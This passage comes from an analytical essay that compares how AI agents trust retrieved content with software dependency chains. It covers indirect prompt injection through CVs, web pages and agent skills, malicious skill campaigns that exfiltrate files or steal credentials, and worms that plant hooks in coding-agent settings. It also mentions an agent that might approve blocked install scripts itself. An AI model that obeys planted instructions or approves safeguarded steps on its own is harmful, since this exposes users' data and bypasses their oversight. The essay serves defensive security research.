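# Transitive trust in what AI agents retrieve, and its parallels with software dependency attacks

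## What agents read and what software packages depend on

Transitive trust means relying on a source because something already trusted points to it, without checking the source itself. Software has relied on this kind of trust for decades. A programmer who adds one package of ready-made code to a project usually also gets the other packages it needs, and the finished program uses them all. AI agents now trust text in the same way. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools, for instance to read files, browse the web or run commands. An agent told to install a program may open the program's instructions, follow a link to a second page, and carry out the steps there, although the user chose only the instructions and may never have seen the second page.

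Agent security researchers already use terms from software security. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the marketplaces where people share add-ons for agents as part of a supply chain, meaning all the outside components a product depends on and the people behind them. Agent retrieval and software dependencies are very similar in who picks the components, but less similar in what happens when a component arrives.

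### The text an agent works from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, which Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares to "working memory". The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, the results those tools return, and the model's own output. In Anthropic's current Claude models, it can hold a million tokens, roughly the length of several novels.

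An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes its next request based on everything there. Over a long task, much of what accumulates there can be retrieved content, meaning anything the agent reads that its user did not write, including web pages, files, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

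Some of that content may contain instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone plants instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The paper showed that this worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. The attacker only needs access to something the model will read, not to the model or the user's conversation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

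Greshake and colleagues noted early on that a short planted instruction could send the model to another source for a longer one, so the first document would contain very little for anyone to notice.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have mostly fixed. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Early sites built each command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type a fragment of SQL and have the database run it. The fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. This works because databases handle commands and stored values differently.

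A language model has no such difference to rely on. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the user's request and the retrieved page as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags register inside the model. They placed identical passages of web text inside different role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tags varied, the probes could learn nothing else. The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about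 gardening. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the probes gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. When the researchers re-tagged the whole conversation as user text, the average for those passages was still 85%. The model's internal activity reflected how the text sounded much more than how it was tagged.

Ye and colleagues found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where they showed the most. An agent can therefore give a web page some of a user's authority if the page reads like a user's request, whatever tag surrounds it.

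It is still unclear how permanent this is. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no defence can be perfect in a model that converts instructions and data into the same internal representation and has nothing else to enforce a separation. Other designs are possible, and *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one that rotates the internal representation of data so that it differs from that of instructions from the first layer on. Models built this way separate the two better, but still not reliably. In the agents people use today, whether a retrieved sentence acts as information or as a command depends on how the model interprets it, and no rule guarantees the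 outcome.

### Packages, registries and the install command

A package is code that someone has prepared for others to reuse. npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and its *About packages and modules* defines a package as a file or folder described by a package.json file. A registry is the online collection from which a package manager downloads packages by name and version.

The description file also names the other packages that the code needs. GitHub, which hosts code and runs npm, explains the usual distinction between direct and transitive dependencies in *About the dependency graph*. The project itself names its direct dependencies, while transitive dependencies are included only because another package needs them. Transitive dependencies can far outnumber direct ones. One project that GitHub describes named 21 packages but depended on 1,000 in total.

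A developer sets all this in motion with one command. According to npm's documentation, `npm install` fetches a package "and any packages that it depends on", and it does so roughly as follows:

1. It reads the names and acceptable versions in package.json. An entry often allows a range, such as any version 7 release from 7.0.0 upwards.
2. It looks for a lockfile, a record of the exact versions from an earlier install. If those versions still fit the ranges, npm uses them. Otherwise it works out new ones and updates the record.
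3. It does the same for whatever each package needs, until nothing is missing, and puts the files in the project's folder.

Until recently, there was also a fourth step. Any package in the tree, however remote, could include scripts that ran on the developer's machine during the install. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) described the end of that default, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the new version's general release in July. Version 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. By default, it also doesn't fetch dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses, whether the project or another package named them. Older descriptions of what an install command does are therefore out of date, but the change covers only installation, and the downloaded code still runs when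 the project uses it.

### Skills and tool servers

Agents now have something close to software packages, called skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, with optional scripts and reference files, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). Li, Wu and colleagues report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Public collections are large, though counting methods seem to differ. Zhao and colleagues cite at least 67,453 skills on the marketplace ClawHub, more than 963,000 on skills.sh and over 2.27 million collected skill files on SkillsMP.

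Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header giving the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it. Prose instructions follow. The author may also add folders of scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. An agent reaches these secondary files only through another file. The specification recommends, but does not require, that SKILL.md point directly to each of them, so that long chains of references do not form.

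Agents load a skill in three stages, mainly to save space in the context window. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* illustrates the stages with a skill for handling PDF files.

At startup, the agent receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. When a user's request matches a description, such as a request to summarise a PDF, the agent reads all of that skill's SKILL.md, usually under 5,000 tokens. It reads secondary files only if the task requires them. The PDF skill, for example, has a separate guide to filling in forms, which an agent never opens if it only has to summarise a document. A person could therefore watch the skill summarise documents well for a month without learning anything about what that guide contains.

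When the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and gets back what it prints, perhaps just "Validation passed". The source code does not enter the context window. An agent with access to the folder could read the script first, but the loading scheme does not require this. Zhao and colleagues found a skill for editing presentations whose main file lists a mandatory backup as the last editing step. This looks like routine good practice, but the bundled script uploads the user's file to an outside server. An agent following the normal procedure would see only the script's printed output.

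A skill therefore combines scripts, which are ordinary software with the ordinary risks, and instructions, which act on the agent by entering its context window. Li and colleagues point out that the format has no way to separate the author's instructions from other text that the skill brings in while it works. Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill "like installing software" and to look through every file in the folder.

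Agents also reach outside services through tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 so that developers don't have to write a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool. A server supplies descriptions of its tools and, later, the results of using them. Both enter the context window as retrieved content.

### One install, with and without an agent

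npm's documentation explains its install procedure with a small dependency tree in which package A needs B and C, B also needs C, and C needs D. A developer who installs A after reading its description on the registry gets all four packages.

Now suppose another developer wants to try an existing project and tells an agent to set it up. The agent opens the project's README, the introductory file that most projects have, and follows a link to an installation guide on another site. The guide lists package A as a requirement, so the agent runs the install command and gets the same four packages.

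| Item | Developer installs A: who chose it | Who looked at it | Agent sets up the project: who chose it | Who looked at it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| README | (not involved) | | The user, by choosing the project | The agent; perhaps the user |
| Linked guide | (not involved) | | The README's author | The agent |
| Package A | The developer | The developer, who read the description but not the code | The guide's author | The agent, which saw a name and the installer's output |
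| Packages B and C | A's author | Nobody on the project | A's author | Nobody on the project |
| Package D | C's author | Nobody on the project | C's author | Nobody on the project |

In both cases a person made one choice, and the author of each item chose the next. The agent's chain is two links longer, which puts the person's choice further from the code. The first developer picked A directly, whereas the second picked a project and in effect left the choice of A to a stranger who wrote a guide.

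In the table, the agent read the guide, whereas nobody read B, C or D. Reading lets an agent notice that a guide looks wrong, which npm cannot do, but it also exposes the agent to any bad instructions in the guide. By the time the agent is reading a page, the text is in its context window and already shaping its next step. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code for this reason. A developer can study a suspicious package without this risk, because code does nothing until something runs it.

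Package files also list their dependencies in a fixed format, so npm can work out the whole tree before it installs anything, and a developer can preview the result with a dry run. A README's links are mixed into ordinary prose, and only some of them are essential, so a developer can't tell which ones an agent will act on until it reads the file.

npm 12's new approval step for install scripts shows how the two chains can meet. If D contains such a script, npm blocks it and prints a warning. The first developer then decides whether to allow it. In the second case, the agent receives the warning. Because approval is a command, the agent might approve the script itself unless its permissions reserve that decision for the user.

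## How trust passes along a chain of sources

The developer who asked an agent to set up a project chose only the project, but ended up depending on a stranger's guide and four packages. She trusts the project, and its author evidently trusted the guide, but it doesn't necessarily follow that she should trust the guide. People routinely reason as if it did, and much of software relies on that reasoning. How much this matters depends on how long the chain gets and how each new link is added.

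### Why trusting one source is no reason to trust the next

"Taller than" is a transitive relation because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cat, Ann must be taller than Cat. Trust would be transitive if A had to trust C whenever A trusted B and B trusted C. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued that designers of secure systems often assume trust is transitive when they don't need to. They objected most to systems in which B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent, or even A's knowledge, because A then can't limit its own risk.

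*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an everyday example. Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and he recommends Carol, who has always looked after his car very well. But Carol gives Bob special treatment because she is attracted to him, so Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was honest, and he was right to trust Carol with his own car.

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang distinguishes between trusting a source to do something and trusting it to recommend others. The story treats the two as the same, but a programmer who writes excellent code may still be careless about which guides he links to in his README. To rely on a source four links away, Alice needs everyone in between to be a good judge of other people's judgement, and she usually knows nothing about most of them.

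Christianson also tries to prove that trust is transitive, in order to show where the proof fails. He treats trust as a rule of inference:

*A trusts B about X* means: if A believes that B says X, then A believes X.

Suppose that Alice trusts Bob in this sense, knows that Bob trusts Carol about X, and hears Carol say X. Alice might reason that Bob, had he heard Carol, would now believe X. Because she considers Bob competent, she takes whatever he would believe here to be probably true, and she concludes X. This is a mistake because Carol said X to Alice, who has no grounds for assuming that Carol would have said the same thing to Bob or meant the same thing by it.

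In his counterexample, Carol holds a backup key that Bob needs online, and she faces a permanent shutdown while Bob is away. She can publish the key to preserve Bob's access, or destroy it to prevent anyone else from gaining access. Bob has a policy for this situation, which Carol knows and Alice doesn't. Carol gives Alice a string of characters, tells her it is Bob's key, and asks her to pass it on. Bob will understand from this message that Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now falsely believes that the string is Bob's key, although Bob has told her nothing and Carol has done exactly what Bob trusted her to do.

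Linked text can create the same gap without any secret arrangement. A README's author reads a guide and links to it, expecting a human reader who will type the commands and stop if something looks odd. Months later, an agent with access to somebody's files reads the guide and carries out every step. The author approved of the guide for a different reader in a different situation.

Reliance, however, does pass along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob for a job and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. Christianson distinguishes reliance from trust because reliance need not involve the same risk. In his example, Bob issues security certificates based on tests that Carol runs. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them if she has the skill, instead of taking Bob's or Carol's word. Linked content creates this reliance automatically, whether or not anyone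 checks the content.

### Why people extend trust anyway

Christianson points out that Alice usually accepts a risk online because otherwise she can't do what she set out to do. He shows how far this can go with the example of certification authorities, which vouch for people's encryption keys. In a simple tree of authorities, each customer deals only with the one directly above her. To get a stranger's key, she has to accept the word of her own authority, the one above it, and another on the stranger's side. Because strangers may be anywhere in the tree, she ends up having to trust all of it.

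Software tools build in a similar assumption. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) note that JavaScript has no separation of privileges between packages, so any package, however far down the dependency chain, can do whatever the application can. A developer who trusts a package to format dates but not to open network connections has no way to express that in the language.

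Trust in a skill is also long-lasting. Li and colleagues describe a consent gap in which a user approves a skill once and it can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. How much the approved skill can access depends on the product. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but with the user's own privileges in Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation modes too.

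Checking everything isn't a complete answer either. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why in his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into a form a machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing copy has to translate each new version. Thompson's attack exploited this in three steps.

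1. He added code to the compiler that recognised Unix's login program and mistranslated it, so that it would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
2. He added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces whenever it translated a new compiler.
3. He translated this version once, installed the result, and deleted both pieces from the source.

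After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, but every new compiler still reproduced the trap. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A narrower lesson, that an inspection is only as reliable as the tools used for it, is more useful. Thompson's conclusion, taken literally, would rule out nearly all use of computers, and it doesn't help anyone decide which code to use. The narrower lesson also applies to agents, which may see a web page only through a fetching tool or another model's summary. If either leaves something out, reading the result more carefully won't reveal it.

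### How small risks add up

Zimmermann and colleagues used npm's records up to April 2018 to map the dependencies between 676,539 packages. They found that installing one package meant trusting, on average, 79 other packages, including indirect dependencies, and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions of those packages. The average number of direct dependencies rose only from 1.3 in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, but each of those has its own dependencies, so the total grew much faster.

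Small doubts about each source add up over a set of this size. If each of 79 sources is sound with probability 0.99, and their failures are independent, the probability that all are sound is 0.99^79, or about 0.45. At 0.999 each, it is about 0.92. For the whole set to be sound with 95% probability, each source would need to have less than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being bad.

Sources are independent if learning that one is bad doesn't change how likely the others are to be bad, which isn't the case for npm packages. With 79 packages and 39 maintainers, many packages share a maintainer, and an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can corrupt all of that maintainer's packages at once. In a simple model where each package has one maintainer and is compromised only through that maintainer's account, there are 39 independent risks instead of 79.

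| Chance that each source is sound | All 79 sound, if packages fail independently | All 79 sound, if they fail with their 39 maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.9999 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

Sharing therefore makes a given project more likely to escape compromise altogether. Without any assumption about how failures are correlated, a 0.99 chance that each package is safe only puts the chance that the whole set is safe between 0.21 and 0.99. The model understates the risk in one way, since popular packages tend to have several maintainers (2.83 on average among the top 5,000), and any of them can publish a bad version.

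When many projects rely on the same maintainer and that maintainer's account is compromised, those projects fail on the same day. In npm, Zimmermann and colleagues found 391 maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and the five packages with the widest reach each fed into between 134,774 and 166,086 others. Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of npm. The researchers picked these twenty one at a time, each time adding whoever reached the most new packages, because finding the best possible set is computationally too hard, so another group of twenty might reach even more.

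Concentration also helps defenders. The same researchers estimate that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts, and that vetting the 1,500 packages that others depend on most would cut the average number of unvetted packages per install tenfold. But new releases would need vetting too, and one new release of each of the top 400 packages adds up to over 100,000 changed lines of code. These numbers are eight years old and npm has changed since, so they are better evidence of the network's shape than of its present size.

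### Chains on the web

Web pages form chains too. A news site may load a widget from one company, and the widget may load an advert from another company that the site's owner has never dealt with. Ikram, Masood and colleagues (2019), in *The Chain of Implicit Trust*, traced these chains on the main pages of about 200,000 popular websites. About half of the sites, and 55% of the 10,000 most popular, showed content they had not loaded directly. The chains stayed below three levels on 85% of sites. The longest had 38 levels, on a Russian news site where an advertising company and another site kept loading content from each other.

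The researchers also checked the outside companies' domains with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 68 security tools, and called a domain suspicious if at least ten of them flagged it. Only 1.2% of the domains were suspicious, yet 73% of the websites loaded something from one. Independent choices would not produce that result. The median site loaded 27 outside resources. If each came from a domain picked at random, the chance of at least one suspicious domain among them would be about 28%. The real figure is so much higher because a few suspicious domains are very popular. (It isn't a malware rate: "suspicious" also covers milder faults, such as sending private data without encryption.)

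Ikram and colleagues found that suspicious scripts further down a chain made more requests of their own. Site owners are also least able to see what loads that far down the chain.

### How many skills point elsewhere

No comparable map exists for what agents read, but two security companies have counted outside references in skills. PromptArmor's *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* is the larger count, covering 1,046,413 skills from six marketplaces after duplicates were removed. It found that 545,555 of them, or 52%, referred to at least one outside package or web address. Web addresses appeared in 522,456 skills and packages in 133,074, so about 110,000 skills had both.

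The security firm AIR found that 17,822 of 142,836 skills, or about 12%, rely on outside instructions that someone could later change. PromptArmor's count is higher, probably mostly because it included any web address. It found 82,084 skills with links to documentation or reference pages, 65,269 with placeholder addresses like those in sample code, and 12,206 with local or numeric addresses. (One skill can appear in several categories.) Many of these links lead nowhere, or to a page that an agent would never need to open. Others lead to a service that the skill sends data to, which may be a privacy problem but doesn't let a stranger control what the agent does next. The two companies also examined different collections of skills, which may explain part of the difference.

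AIR's narrower definition better captures the passing on of trust, while PromptArmor's figure is closer to an upper limit on how many skills visibly point elsewhere. Both deserve some caution because both companies have a commercial interest. PromptArmor offers to detect these risks, and AIR is launching a managed marketplace for skills, according to The Hacker News (2026).

PromptArmor's count also covers only what a skill refers to directly, not what those references depend on. Some 61,891 skills use npm packages. If those packages resemble the average npm package in 2018, each depends on dozens of others that the skill doesn't mention.

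PromptArmor collected about 1.95 million skills, and nearly half were copies of skills already in the collection. A user who finds the same instructions in three marketplaces may take this as independent confirmation, but all three could be copies of one person's file.

### How an agent picks its next source

Zimmermann and colleagues could build their whole map from npm's records, without installing any packages, because packages declare their dependencies. Web pages have no such declarations, so Ikram and colleagues had to open each page in a real browser and record every request it sent. To map an agent's sources, a researcher would likewise have to run the agent and record what it retrieves.

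With an agent, even that would give only a partial answer. An agent chooses its next source by interpreting text. It may open the second link on a page in one run and the fourth in another, or ignore both and search the web, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and each choice depends on everything the agent has read so far. Without a lockfile, npm's results can also differ between installs, but only within the declared version ranges and by a fixed rule. A reviewer can use a log of the agent's session to see which pages it opened, but not to predict which ones it will open in the next run.

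Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier and stricter kind of add-on that OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Each plugin came with a manifest, a formal list of the operations it could perform and the kinds of input each one took. Reviewers examined a plugin before publication, and it could do nothing outside its list. However, plugins were harder to write than skills, and few people used them. A skill's author only has to write prose, and the format doesn't require the author to state which files, sites or services the skill will use. Li and colleagues conclude that even where a product confines a skill to a restricted environment, neither the user nor an auditing tool can judge whether the restrictions are adequate, because nobody has stated what the skill needs.

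Agents also have some choice over where a chain begins. They pick skills based on descriptions that the skills' authors wrote, and the major marketplaces don't require a security review before publication. A skill's text can then direct the agent to another source. PromptArmor found a family of 76 malicious skills that present an unknown program as a prerequisite for using Google's services and tell the agent to download it from a stranger's repository. A person might wonder why Gmail needs the program, but an agent working through a list of requirements may treat it like any other requirement.

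An agent that has to find its own tools can reach an unvetted repository without a malicious skill leading it there. If a user asks for a program that converts an unusual file format, the agent may search, compare a few project descriptions and install one. The user chose the goal, but nobody she trusts recommended that repository. Strictly speaking, trust hasn't passed along a chain, because only the agent's own judgement connects the user to the code.

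### Where checking can fail

Scrutiny can fall along a chain for three separate reasons, and fixing one of them does little for the others.

Sometimes nobody reads the content. A person who approves a skill may read its main file but not its reference files, and hardly anyone reads through 79 packages. The agent may run a script without reading its source code. More review would help in these cases, if the reviewer has time and knows which files and pages to check.

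In other cases, the reader sees the content but credits it to whoever pointed to it. Alice could visit Carol's garage herself and still judge it by Bob's opinion. Similarly, each skill in a GitHub collection can appear to share the collection's stars, as AIR's fake skill did after a collection with around 36,000 stars accepted it. An agent could make this mistake by treating a linked page as part of the document the user gave it. Showing the reader more text doesn't help, because the reader already sees the text and is wrong about whose it is. One response that doesn't depend on the reader's judgement is to limit an agent to the authority of the least trusted source it has read.

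Content can also change after an honest and competent check. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes review time and runtime as "two different moments", and whoever controls a linked page can rewrite it between them. Web content also changes often without an attacker. Ikram and colleagues revisited 1,500 sites every day for two and a half weeks and found that, on average, 35 domains the sites had loaded directly and 232 that had arrived only through other domains were missing the next day. Some of these changes may just be rotating adverts, but a reviewer's approval of everything on one of those pages could have been out of date by the following morning.

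## How attackers have used software dependencies

An attacker who wants to run code on many machines can break into each one or tamper with something their owners will install anyway. Attackers have found several ways to do such tampering, and most have at least a partial counterpart involving agents. The agent cases are recent and few. Li and colleagues analyse seven documented incidents involving skills, and only two, ClawHavoc and a campaign that Zenity Labs exposed in the summer of 2026, appear to have been the work of real attackers rather than researchers.

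### A new maintainer adds a dependency

In 2018, event-stream, a small JavaScript package for handling data as it arrives, had about two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and when a stranger offered to maintain it, Tarr gave them the publishing rights. The new maintainer made some harmless changes and then, in September, released a version that depended on a little-known package called flatmap-stream.

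The flatmap-stream package was clean when event-stream added it as a dependency. Almost four weeks later, an update to flatmap-stream added harmful code, and new installs picked it up because event-stream accepted a range of versions. By then, the maintainer had removed the dependency from event-stream's latest release. Anyone who checked the current code would have found nothing wrong, but projects that accepted the older release still received flatmap-stream.

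Reading flatmap-stream's public source code wouldn't have helped either, because the harmful part was only in the compressed file on npm. Most of it was encrypted, and the decryption key was the text of the package description for Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The payload reached a huge number of machines but stayed encrypted in every project except Copay, where it tried to steal the private keys to wallets with large balances.

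Developers found the harmful code by luck. It called an outdated encryption function, which made Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, print a warning. One developer traced the warning to flatmap-stream and reported it in November, more than six weeks after the harmful update. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026), published in December, describes a similar trick with keys in packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python. A scanner that opened one of those packages without its dependencies would presumably have found the malware still locked.

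None of the seven skill incidents involves a stranger taking over an established skill. However, researchers at the security company SafeDep reproduced the second half of the attack in January 2026. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers wrote a skill whose script requested a package without fixing its version. The package could be harmless, or not yet exist, when a reviewer looked at the skill. A harmful version published later would run the next time an agent used the script, even though the skill's own files had not changed.

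### Names that lead to the wrong package

Many companies keep their own packages on an internal registry. Their package managers often also check the public registry, and some take whichever copy has the higher version number. The security researcher Alex Birsan realised that anyone who knew the name of an internal package could publish a public one with the same name and a very high version number. He collected such names from files that companies had left public. In February 2021, he reported that his packages had run inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal.

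This is called dependency confusion. Birsan tested only companies that allowed it, and his code sent back little more than what he needed to identify the machine. The victims had trusted packages written by their own colleagues, but reviewing those packages would not have helped, because the installer never fetched them. A more harmful case followed at the end of 2022. Test builds of the machine learning library PyTorch needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own index. For several days, some users instead got a public package of the same name, which uploaded private files from their machines.

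Attackers still use the method. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a group of 33 npm packages that relied on it. The packages ran during installation and only gathered information about the developer's machine, but their operators could turn on other functions from their own server.

An older method is to give a package a name that people will mistake for another's. In 2017, someone published "crossenv" to catch people looking for the popular package cross-env. In a newer variation, attackers can register names that language models tend to invent, since the models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Particle.news' *'PhantomRaven' Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* reports that this campaign used such names and reached more than 86,000 downloads. Its packages fetched the harmful code from the attackers' server during installation instead of declaring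 dependencies in the usual way, so a scanner that looked only at the registry's copy missed it. npm 12 now blocks such fetches by default.

The ClawHavoc campaign used lookalike names to spread malicious skills for AI agents. According to Li and colleagues, the security company Koi Security began auditing the skill marketplace ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed the campaign on 1 February. Within days, other analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and inflated the download counts and ratings so that the fakes ranked above the originals. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub.

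In this case the victims chose the harmful item itself because of its false name and false ratings. They could have read the files, but few people who pick the top result in a marketplace do.

Impersonation seems to be common on other marketplaces too. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026. Pattern matching flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran these in isolated environments containing fake credentials. They manually reviewed the 762 that did something questionable and confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, produced 54.1% of the malicious skills. The confirmed skills make up about 0.16% of the collection, but the true share could be higher because the researchers did not run the skills that matched no pattern.

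The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. Better detection or the growth of the marketplaces may explain part of that rise.

None of the seven incidents involved dependency confusion in the strict sense, where a public skill displaces a company's private one. The closest thing is probably scope squatting, which Underhill (2026) warned about in June in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. A scope is the prefix that shows who a package belongs to, and a squatter claims one that users would associate with somebody else.

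### Trust earned over years

The attack on xz took much more patience. xz is a set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux system, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for a second maintainer. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

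In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a back door. The payload was in two of xz's compressed test files. A compression program needs damaged and odd-looking test files, so nobody expects to be able to read them. A few extra lines in the build instructions extracted the payload and added it to the finished program. Those lines were not in the public source code, only in the release archives, the bundles from which Linux distributions usually build their software.

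The backdoor in xz targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't need xz, but several distributions modify it to work with another component, systemd, whose library loaded the one from xz. An administrator who trusted OpenSSH therefore also depended on a compression library two links away, which OpenSSH's developers had not chosen. Anyone with the matching secret key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in.

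Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the back door had reached test and fast-moving versions of Debian, Fedora and a few other distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. It would probably have reached those within months if Freund hadn't investigated.

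Jia Tan spent two years earning trust, but no similar effort to attack agents has been documented. One would be surprising, because the skill format has existed only since October 2025. Attackers also have less reason to spend years earning trust, because AIR's fake skill gained the reputation of a popular collection through a single accepted contribution.

### Stolen publishing rights

Attackers can skip all of this by stealing a maintainer's publishing credentials. GitHub (2026) describes a common sequence in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, its account of recent attacks. The attacker first gets into one project, often by tricking a maintainer into giving up a password or exploiting a mistake in the project's automated build. Malware in that project's next release then collects credentials from the machines that install it, and the attacker uses those credentials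 to publish more malicious releases.

The Shai-Hulud worm automated that last step in September 2025. A worm is malware that spreads without further help from its author. According to Snyk, a security company, Shai-Hulud stole each victim's npm credential and used it to publish infected versions of every other package the credential could change. A second wave in November reached more than 600 packages, including some from Zapier and Postman.

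It has had several successors in 2026. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts 404 malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in a wave on 11 May. The security company StepSecurity found that the malware read secrets directly from build machines' memory, and that the malicious packages carried valid signed statements of their origin.

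A larger wave, known as ChainDrop, began on 4 August. *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj) lists keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache among the first packages affected. Many developers use these packages without ever having heard of them. ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, depends on file-entry-cache, which depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv.

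Reports differ on how many npm packages the ChainDrop worm compromised. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the lower count, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* relies on the security company Aikido for the higher one. The two billion figure measures the packages' normal monthly installs, not infections, because only people who installed a compromised version while it was available were at risk. The worm also needed permission to run install scripts. npm 12 blocks these scripts by default, but it was only weeks old, so many machines were presumably still running earlier versions. In October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported another affected package.

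GitHub's main advice is to remove long-lived credentials and use trusted publishing, in which the registry recognises a project's build service and the project stores no publishing credential. This removes the credential that a worm can most easily steal. It helps less if the worm is already running inside the build, and according to OSV, a public vulnerability database, ChainDrop could also publish through trusted publishing. GitHub has also added an optional step that holds each new release until a person approves it, which should stop a worm that has only the build's credentials.

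Both of the 2026 worms used agents. The May worm left hooks, commands that run automatically at certain moments, in the settings of the coding agent Claude Code. According to OSV, the August worm planted similar hooks in the repositories it reached, to start the malware when a developer or a coding agent opened a copy. Opening a project, which most people consider safe, was then enough to cause an infection.

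These hooks are ordinary code, and the agent only triggers them. A worm made of text, which one agent reads and passes to the next, has so far appeared only in research. Li and colleagues found no public incident of that kind among skills. The compromise of the coding agent Cline in early 2026 partly resembled such a worm, since text planted for a project's AI assistant led to an unauthorised npm release, but that release did not spread itself.

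### Attacks on the software around agents

Several of this year's targets were packages that developers use to build agents. These packages are attractive to attackers because the machines that run agents tend to hold credentials for many services.

In March 2026, the group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling many different language models. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a program that checks other software for known weaknesses. TeamPCP stole a credential from Trivy's project and, on 19 March, replaced the code behind most version labels of two Trivy components, as attackers had done to the component tj-actions a year earlier. Projects that used those labels ran the new code at their next build. The code stole credentials, which TeamPCP used to attack other projects, including LiteLLM.

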